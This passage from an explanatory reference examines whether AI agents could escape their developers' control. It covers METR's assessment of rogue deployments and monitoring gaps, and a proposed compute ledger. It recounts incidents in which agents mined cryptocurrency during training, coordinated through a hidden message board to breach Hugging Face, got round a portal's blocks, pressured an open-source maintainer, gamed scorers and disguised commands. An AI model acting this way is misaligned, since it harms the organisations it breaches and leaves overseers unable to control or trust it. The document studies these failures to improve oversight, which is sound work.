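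Stolen hardware costs the agent nothing, but the supply of suitable machines is limited. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable processors. They expect this fraction to grow as capable models get smaller and more organisations install AI chips.

The shortage of targets lowers $R$ as a population grows, because more and more attacks hit machines that already have a copy. If copies choose targets at random and a share $f$ of suitable machines is already occupied, the reproduction number falls to $R(1-f)$. Growth stops when

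$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

With an initial $R$ of 1.2, the population levels off when copies occupy a sixth of the suitable machines, assuming that cleaned machines can be infected again. With 600 suitable servers, that would be about 100 copies.

Copies that contain only the agent program can run on much smaller machines, as the worm did, but they need a model running elsewhere. Defenders would then have fewer machines to find. A server that runs a large model also leaves traces, such as very large file transfers and sustained processor use. Air and colleagues point out that both are routine at organisations that work with AI, so they would stand out mainly on networks where nobody normally runs large models.

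### How good is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues assess studies for three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test of self-replication has poor construct validity if an agent can pass by copying an unrelated file. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability, such as obtaining a machine as well as installing a model on it. External validity is whether the result would carry over to real use.

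Three of the researchers rated each kind of validity in each study as reasonable, in need of caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single insufficient rating makes a study's evidence "speculative". If most of the ratings are "in need of caution", the property is labelled "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the study's findings. If most are "reasonable", the label is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

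For autonomous replication, the review covers only Pan's experiment and RepliBench, both of which tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. It rates both studies as reasonable on construct validity and gives them a caution on the other two criteria. It counts Pan's experiment as weakly plausible evidence because the agents could copy themselves, and RepliBench as weakly implausible evidence because the models fell short of what replication would require. With one study on each side, the overall rating is "speculative".

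Both studies were good enough to count, and they disagree partly because they differ in scope. Pan's team tested whether an agent with access could install a copy, while RepliBench covered a much wider range of obstacles, so both results could be right. Uuk and colleagues find that a more generous scorer could reach a rating of "weakly plausible".

They did not score the experiments from 2026, but their published rules suggest how those experiments might affect the rating. The Palisade experiment would probably count most, because the Qwen agents broke in, copied their own weights and produced copies that could repeat the process. The worm would add evidence from a larger and more varied network. If both received ratings like Pan's, there would be three studies with evidence for the ability and one with evidence against it, which would probably raise the rating to "weakly plausible". The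 Shanghai test is less likely to change the rating, since it used models of the same generation and kept the copies inside one cluster. The server network would not count, because no AI model made its decisions.

The rating could hardly go higher under these rules, because a property can be "highly plausible" only if no study points even weakly the other way. RepliBench's results for 2025 models would therefore block that rating for 2026 models too. A review of an ability that changes quickly needs some way to set aside outdated negative results.

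Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous abilities, because the most realistic test of replication would be to release an agent on real networks. Researchers could still learn a lot more from closed networks. For instance, adding a team of defenders to the worm's test network would let researchers measure how long copies survive and replace the invented removal times with measured ones.

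## Audits of agents inside AI companies

Engineers at an AI company launch jobs every day on one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world, and when they hand work to the company's own agent, they usually let it use the same tools. Unlike an agent on the open internet, it can get compute (computing power) without earning money to rent machines, passing an identity check or finding a vulnerable server with enough memory to break into. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) compares AI companies to banks, because a system seeking compute would go where the compute is, just as robbers go where the money is.

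Agents also get access to these chips before the public knows their model exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A safety test at release would come too late to prevent anything an agent did in those weeks.

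The developer also has an advantage, because it can see the logs and stop any job on its own chips. An agent inside the company may therefore control a lot of compute but should find it hard to keep that control. In 2026, outside auditors began checking whether this is true.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. The first was a pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could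 do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed whole companies instead of single models because an agent's chances of success depend on its permissions and monitoring as well as on the model.

The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR based its answer on six key facts, which it sorted into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

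METR assessed the agents' capabilities with four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher also tested whether Anthropic's best internal models could tell 16 effective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and the models did about as well as chance.

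Agents were also bad at making money. In one case that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. An agent with that record could rent a chip only until its starting money ran out. It would have much better prospects running on its developer's chips.

The evidence on motive comes mostly from cheating. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the agent was told to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead.

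Wiblin argues that running out of credit is the main reason an agent in 2026 might start a rogue deployment. Agents usually work within a compute limit, and training rewards them for appearing to succeed, so they can benefit from taking extra compute. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence that doesn't require a wish to survive or take over. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

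The evidence was mixed on whether the agents had the opportunity to carry out a plot undetected. The most advanced models still needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads their reasoning would probably catch a plot. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it had gaps.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. He estimated that a deeply misaligned model taking rogue actions there would get caught within a few days, or weeks at most. METR adds that if the monitors had also read Rein's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught him almost immediately. His estimate is one of the few available figures for how long an AI company would take to detect a rogue model, but it is one person's judgement about one company.

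### Grading a rogue deployment

METR grades the robustness of a rogue deployment by how much effort the company would need to find and end it. The least robust deployments survive only because nobody looks closely. A more robust one would stay hidden during an active investigation, and a still more robust one would keep running even if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

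Wiblin explains that such a deployment would probably not last because the agent would have to keep its credentials working, maintain backup copies and keep its records consistent, and a single inconsistency could expose it. Even with a 90% chance of success at each step, an agent would complete 20 independent steps only about 12% of the time.

Wiblin reports that an agent could take roughly as much compute as its human user could access. He describes the foothold available at Anthropic as enough compute to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. The amount would vary greatly with the user. An agent helping a new employee with a quota of eight chips could start with eight, while one helping someone who manages large training runs might start with thousands. To estimate the largest possible deployment, an auditor would need to know the quotas of the people who give agents their full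 access, especially the largest quotas.

These grades come closer to assessing effective control than anything in the replication experiments, because they take account of people trying to remove the agents. But they are judgements, as METR did not start a rogue deployment and time how long the company took to end it. The word "plausibly" does not specify a probability, and the conclusion about active investigations covers only deployments of significant scale, so a very small one might survive an investigation. The grade depends on the company as well as the agent, since the same deployment would be more robust at a company with fewer security staff.

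### Limits of the pilot

METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information. METR also lists several ways in which the pilot fell short of robust accountability.

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the ones that stayed would make the industry look safer than it was.

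The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective decision. It needs good relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell from the public report which company's agents could reach the most compute.

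All of these limits would tend to make the findings more reassuring. METR still concluded that agents could start a small rogue deployment, which makes that conclusion fairly credible. Its conclusion that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust depends more on trust in METR and in what the companies chose to share.

The reassuring conclusion is also probably out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and newer models have solved AISI's hardest cyber range. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but as of October, the list of assessments in its *Featured Research* included only the first Frontier Risk Report. The assessments of Anthropic that METR published in October and November covered other questions.

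### What companies count

AI companies publish figures on how much work they delegate to agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. This number gives an idea of how widely the company uses agents, but it is a very poor measure of how much compute they direct. If each agent kept a tenth of a chip busy on average, running all 30,000 would take 3,000 chips. A single agent that launched a training run on 10,000 chips would direct more than three times that much compute.

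The chips that run an agent are different from the chips it directs. A count of agents measures neither, and a count from one platform also leaves out agents elsewhere in the company.

According to Anthropic's automation index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The increase suggests that the company was quickly delegating more responsibility. But the index doesn't measure how much of the company's computing power Claude used. That 26% of the work could use 2% of the company's chips if it consisted of small experiments, or 60% if it included the largest training runs. The index also doesn't show whether Claude could start a large run without a person's approval.

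Figures on code are less directly related to compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers another of the company's measures, but who wrote a program doesn't determine who runs it or on how many machines. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa has examined what this means for researchers' total output, using a model that some of his colleagues dispute. If a project needs equal time for coding and other work, even instant coding would only double the number of projects a researcher can finish. An eightfold increase in code can therefore accompany a much smaller increase in research.

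In November 2026, METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Neither figure measures control, because a model could greatly speed up research by giving good advice to people who start every job themselves. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

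Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw for the study, which includes Anthropic's spending over time on running AI agents. Someone who knew the price per chip-hour could use that spending to work out how much compute the agents used, though the total would not necessarily include the experiments and training runs they launched.

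### A compute ledger

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. A company could see much more if it kept a ledger of the compute and money its agents can use. The suggestion below for what to record is this reference's own.

| Entry | What it would show |
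|---|---|
| Chip-hours by requester | How much compute each person and each agent used, both to run the agent and for the jobs it launched |
| Credentials held | Which machines, data and accounts each agent could reach, including those it had never used |
| Spending authority | How much each agent could spend without approval, per purchase and in total |
| Jobs no person can account for | Compute that may be outside anyone's control, and how long each job ran before somebody asked about it |

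A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. To record chip-hours by requester, the company has to give each agent its own identity. If an agent works under an employee's name, the ledger will list its jobs as the employee's. Agents can also start other agents, so each job needs a record of the whole chain of requests back to a person.

The entries for credentials and spending cover control that an agent has but does not use, which chip-hours would not measure. For example, an agent with access to 5,000 idle chips may be able to start a job on all of them tonight. Auditors have to add up spending limits across suppliers, as Cloudflare's default caps show.

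The last entry comes from subtraction:

$$U = M - I - E$$

Here $M$ is the number of chip-hours available according to the hardware, $I$ is the number that were idle, $E$ is the number used by jobs that a named person can explain, and $U$ is the unexplained remainder. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, or 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If 200,000 chip-hours were idle and people can explain 2.19 million, 10,000 are left over. That is enough to run about 417 chips for the whole day, or 52 copies of the model if each copy needs eight chips.

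The company would need very accurate records for this to work. A 1% error would be 24,000 chip-hours a day, enough to run 125 copies. The single copy in Wiblin's description would use 192 chip-hours a day, or 0.008% of the total. Nobody would notice that in the overall figures, so the company would have to match every job to a request.

Unexplained compute is not necessarily rogue, since an employee may have forgotten an experiment or left the company while a job was still running. The ledger would show how many such jobs there were and how long they lasted, so the company could tell whether the number was rising.

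Agents should not be able to edit the ledger. Preventing this needs particular care at a company where agents write most of the new code, possibly including the code that schedules jobs and keeps the logs. An auditor could compare the ledger with electricity meter readings or a cloud provider's bills, which the company's own agents are less likely to be able to change.

### Evaluators inside the company

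Someone outside the company would also have to check the ledger. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

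METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The two worked on OpenAI's premises with an escort, used OpenAI's devices, and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

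Evaluators with more access have often been able to publish less of their evidence. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. The company could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to far more, including data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

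Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a ledger's totals, because knowing how many chip-hours are unexplained would not help a competitor train a better model.

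Evaluators can still disagree publicly with a company under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some evaluators have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

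An embedded evaluator could test a compute ledger by drawing chip-hours at random and asking a named person to explain the job behind each one. If 0.1% of chip-hours had no explanation, 3,000 independent draws would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding the single eight-chip copy among 100,000 chips with the same confidence would take about 37,000 draws. The evaluator would do better to have software match every job to a request and then interview people about the jobs that didn't match and a random sample of those that did. The interviews would help catch employees who had approved an agent's job without knowing what it was for.

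## Incidents in which agents took or used resources without permission

METR judged that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Developers and testers have reported several cases that fell somewhat short of one. People had launched all of the agents, but the agents then used chips, credentials or other organisations' servers for purposes that nobody had approved. Nobody designed these cases as tests of control, so they show what agents did when the people in charge weren't expecting it, but they are much messier evidence than an experiment.

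### Cryptocurrency mining during a training run

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model for agents that write and run code. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

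When firewall alerts appeared during training, the team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. The alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared their timestamps with its training logs and found that the agent's own tool use had caused the alerts. The agent had diverted GPU capacity to cryptocurrency mining, and in one case it had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let somebody bypass the firewall. Its instructions included neither action, and it needed neither to complete its tasks. In response, the team built security-related scenarios for testing and training its agents.

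The account doesn't give dates or the number of chips, so it can't be used to calculate how long the mining went undetected or how much compute was stolen. The compute ledger suggested earlier would have missed the mining, because the chip-hours belonged to an approved training job and would have been listed as explained. Only a check on what the job was doing would have caught it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

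In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined the messages and reasoning of agents launched by OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared server that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The vast majority of the agents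 using the message board on the afternoon of 11 July took part, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application on another cloud platform as a base for the attack and stored files in someone's account on a third service.

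Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its live systems, according to a timeline relayed by Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI was alerted on 19 July, when its agents were breaking into its internal systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

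OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. On 12 May, an agent in a training run sent the first message, asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

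Heavy agent traffic crashed the server on 4 July. Responders took it offline and rebuilt it after finding that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

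Of all the incidents, these events come closest to providing a measurement of persistence. Staff removed the agents' foothold on 5 July, and agents regained a similar one within three days. No copy had survived the clean-up. OpenAI itself launched the new agents, and some used a model that had trained while the first message board existed. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every running agent would not have been enough, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left behind.

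Shutting down the model also took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

The incident cannot be used to estimate a reproduction number. The population on the message board grew because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and the agents recruited one another but did not copy themselves.

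### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation, and four of those six runs involved the same organisation.

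All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but that never made it stop.

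Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's infrastructure. The agent had also tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found an email provider that let it register without paying.

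An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and ended the attack.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It tried to notify the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI later disclosed a very similar case in which its models, while being tested by Irregular, broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

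### AISI's tests on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious series of incidents, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

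The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on a person being careful.

### The Medicare portal

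On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. It tried to get figures from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the portal repeatedly blocked it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the blocks, read non-public information and wrote files to an internal server (Republic World, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

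OpenAI learned of the access in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a general government address on 10 September. Staff, who check that inbox once a day, saw the message on 11 September, and the responsible minister heard about it on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. The agency that runs Medicare had reported the matter to Australia's signals intelligence service on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. That service then helped with a forensic investigation.

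The research lab Transluce identified two earlier, apparently unsuccessful attempts by OpenAI agents to break into systems while collecting data. In late May, one agent failed to get some photographs from a digital library at the University of New Mexico, so it looked for weaknesses in the library and then flooded the university's server with requests. Another probed the website of Data USA, which presents federal statistics.

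### From the first action to the announcement

Detection lag depends on what counts as learning of an incident. An organisation may notice strange traffic without knowing that an agent caused it, or know the cause and tell nobody. The table separates these stages and gives the number of days from the first unauthorised action until the developer or tester running the agents reached each one. It gives a range where only the month of an event is known.

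| Case | First action | Noticed something wrong | Traced it to its agents | Told those affected | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | 84–113 | 85–114 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 3 | 3 | Under 10 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 44–74 | 44–74 | 84 | About 97 |

The public learned of the Medicare access from Albanese, not from OpenAI. For Hugging Face, the count of days starts when agents entered the company's live systems. Starting it at the first message between agents on 12 May would lengthen the time to attribution from 9 days to 69. Starting it when agents took over the package server on 26 June would shorten the time to the first alarm to one day. Companies that report a detection lag should therefore state which action they count from and who had to know about the incident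 for the count to end.

In these cases, the developers and testers identified the agent responsible almost immediately after detection because they had logs of their own agents. Hugging Face, which had no such logs, noticed the attack days before OpenAI did but could not identify the source. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the model involved was unknown until OpenAI came forward. An outsider may detect an agent quickly without knowing whom to ask to stop it.

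Firewalls and general security tools caught some of the activity in these cases, and people found the rest months later by reading old records. In no case did a monitor built to watch the agents as they worked raise the first alarm. METR's David Rein had estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within days or weeks. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, but it took place on separate test infrastructure with weaker monitoring, so it does not directly contradict his estimate.

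OpenAI responded by pausing AI training for two weeks and tightening its rules. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new procedures, monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June, when responders knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. It would not have helped in the Medicare incident, where no alarm went off. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, records that Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

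### Containment errors or a search for resources?

Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) On this reading, the agents did what people had asked in an environment that people had set up badly. A good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic had told its models that nothing they could reach was real. AISI had given its agents internet access without telling them how they could use it, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Some of OpenAI's tasks had no solution.

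If this reading is right, accurate instructions, solvable tasks and better-sealed test environments should prevent most incidents. But a poorly sealed environment explains only how an agent got access, not why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that the systems belonged to a real company. The Medicare case fits this reading even less well, because OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research question that required internet access, and the portal was refusing its requests.

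Alternatively, the agents may have been seeking resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. ROME's mining and Mythos 5's attempt to get money for a phone number both appear to be examples. OpenAI reports that some agents on the message board stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

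Nearly everything the agents took, however, had some use in getting a better score. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' results. OpenAI emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

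ROME's mining is harder to explain this way, since it doesn't help with a coding task. Its developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", but an instrumental action serves some goal, and they don't identify one that mining served. The agent may have been trying things at random. If mining had raised its scores, training should have made it more common over time. The team saw no clear pattern in when the alerts occurred, which is weak evidence against a learned tendency to mine.

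The best-supported explanation lies between the two readings, and is that the model may have learned a general habit of getting around whatever stands between it and a high score. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its internal model and found that training had reinforced the probing of forbidden systems, which became more frequent during the run. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Such a habit wouldn't require any interest in resources for their own sake, but it would mean that the behaviour can appear outside a faulty test environment, as it did at Medicare. The security expert Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

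### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Task difficulty already offers a partial test of whether agents overstepped to solve their tasks or merely to gain more access. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents that merely wanted more access would have had reason to join in however hard their task was. AISI's results complicate the suggestion that difficulty was the motive, because some of its agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

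A controlled experiment would give the same model solvable tasks, impossible tasks, and impossible tasks that it could decline without penalty. If the unauthorised actions disappeared when the model could decline, pressure to finish the task would be the likely cause. Researchers could also rerun the Hugging Face situation in a closed network and tell half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents attacked only for the score, those told this should not attempt the attack.

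An agent's behavior after it has succeeded may be even more informative. An agent that needs resources only for a task has no reason to acquire more once the task is over, or to hide what it has. An agent that kept mining after it had earned full marks would be much stronger evidence of resource-seeking than anything in these incidents.

Another possible test, based on Anthropic's cases, is whether a model stops when it learns that its target is real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this but notes that the cases were not a controlled comparison. Each model had only one scenario, so the difference could come from the scenarios. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether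 specific training runs reinforced the behaviour.

All these judgements about motive depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives a model. The records in the Hugging Face case are also slightly suspect, because agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though always on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

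### What a count of incidents leaves out

Few incident reports give the number of occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved. Anthropic found misbehaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found it in 10 of 122, or about one in 12, a rate some 1,900 times as high. The rates differ mostly because AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and chosen hard tasks. Within AISI's tests, agents misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 but only 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs were not independent, because later agents could pick up what earlier ones had left behind. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, where agents have more safeguards and mostly do other kinds of work.

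Companies also choose what to disclose. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then reported that agents had communicated through more than ten other undisclosed websites, though this did not amount to hacking. The US senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports, in a letter to OpenAI, that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures. Wijk and colleagues could publish only what OpenAI did not redact, although they say they mentioned every important redaction. They also admit to weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

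OpenAI has since announced a framework for reporting such incidents faster and has disclosed six more. The growing list of incidents is therefore partly a sign of better reporting, and may also reflect more searching. Anthropic found breaches going back to April only because OpenAI's announcement of the agents' attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review that followed the same attack.

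Nobody can count undetected incidents directly, but two independent searches would allow an estimate. Suppose that a company's own review of its logs finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The outsiders' list suggests that the company finds about half of all incidents, so the total would be around

$$\frac{20 \times 10}{5} = 40,$$

of which 15 would be on neither list. The true number would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the noisiest agents. An agent that used a little spare compute and triggered no alarm would probably be missing from both.

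## Locating and monitoring AI chips on the ground

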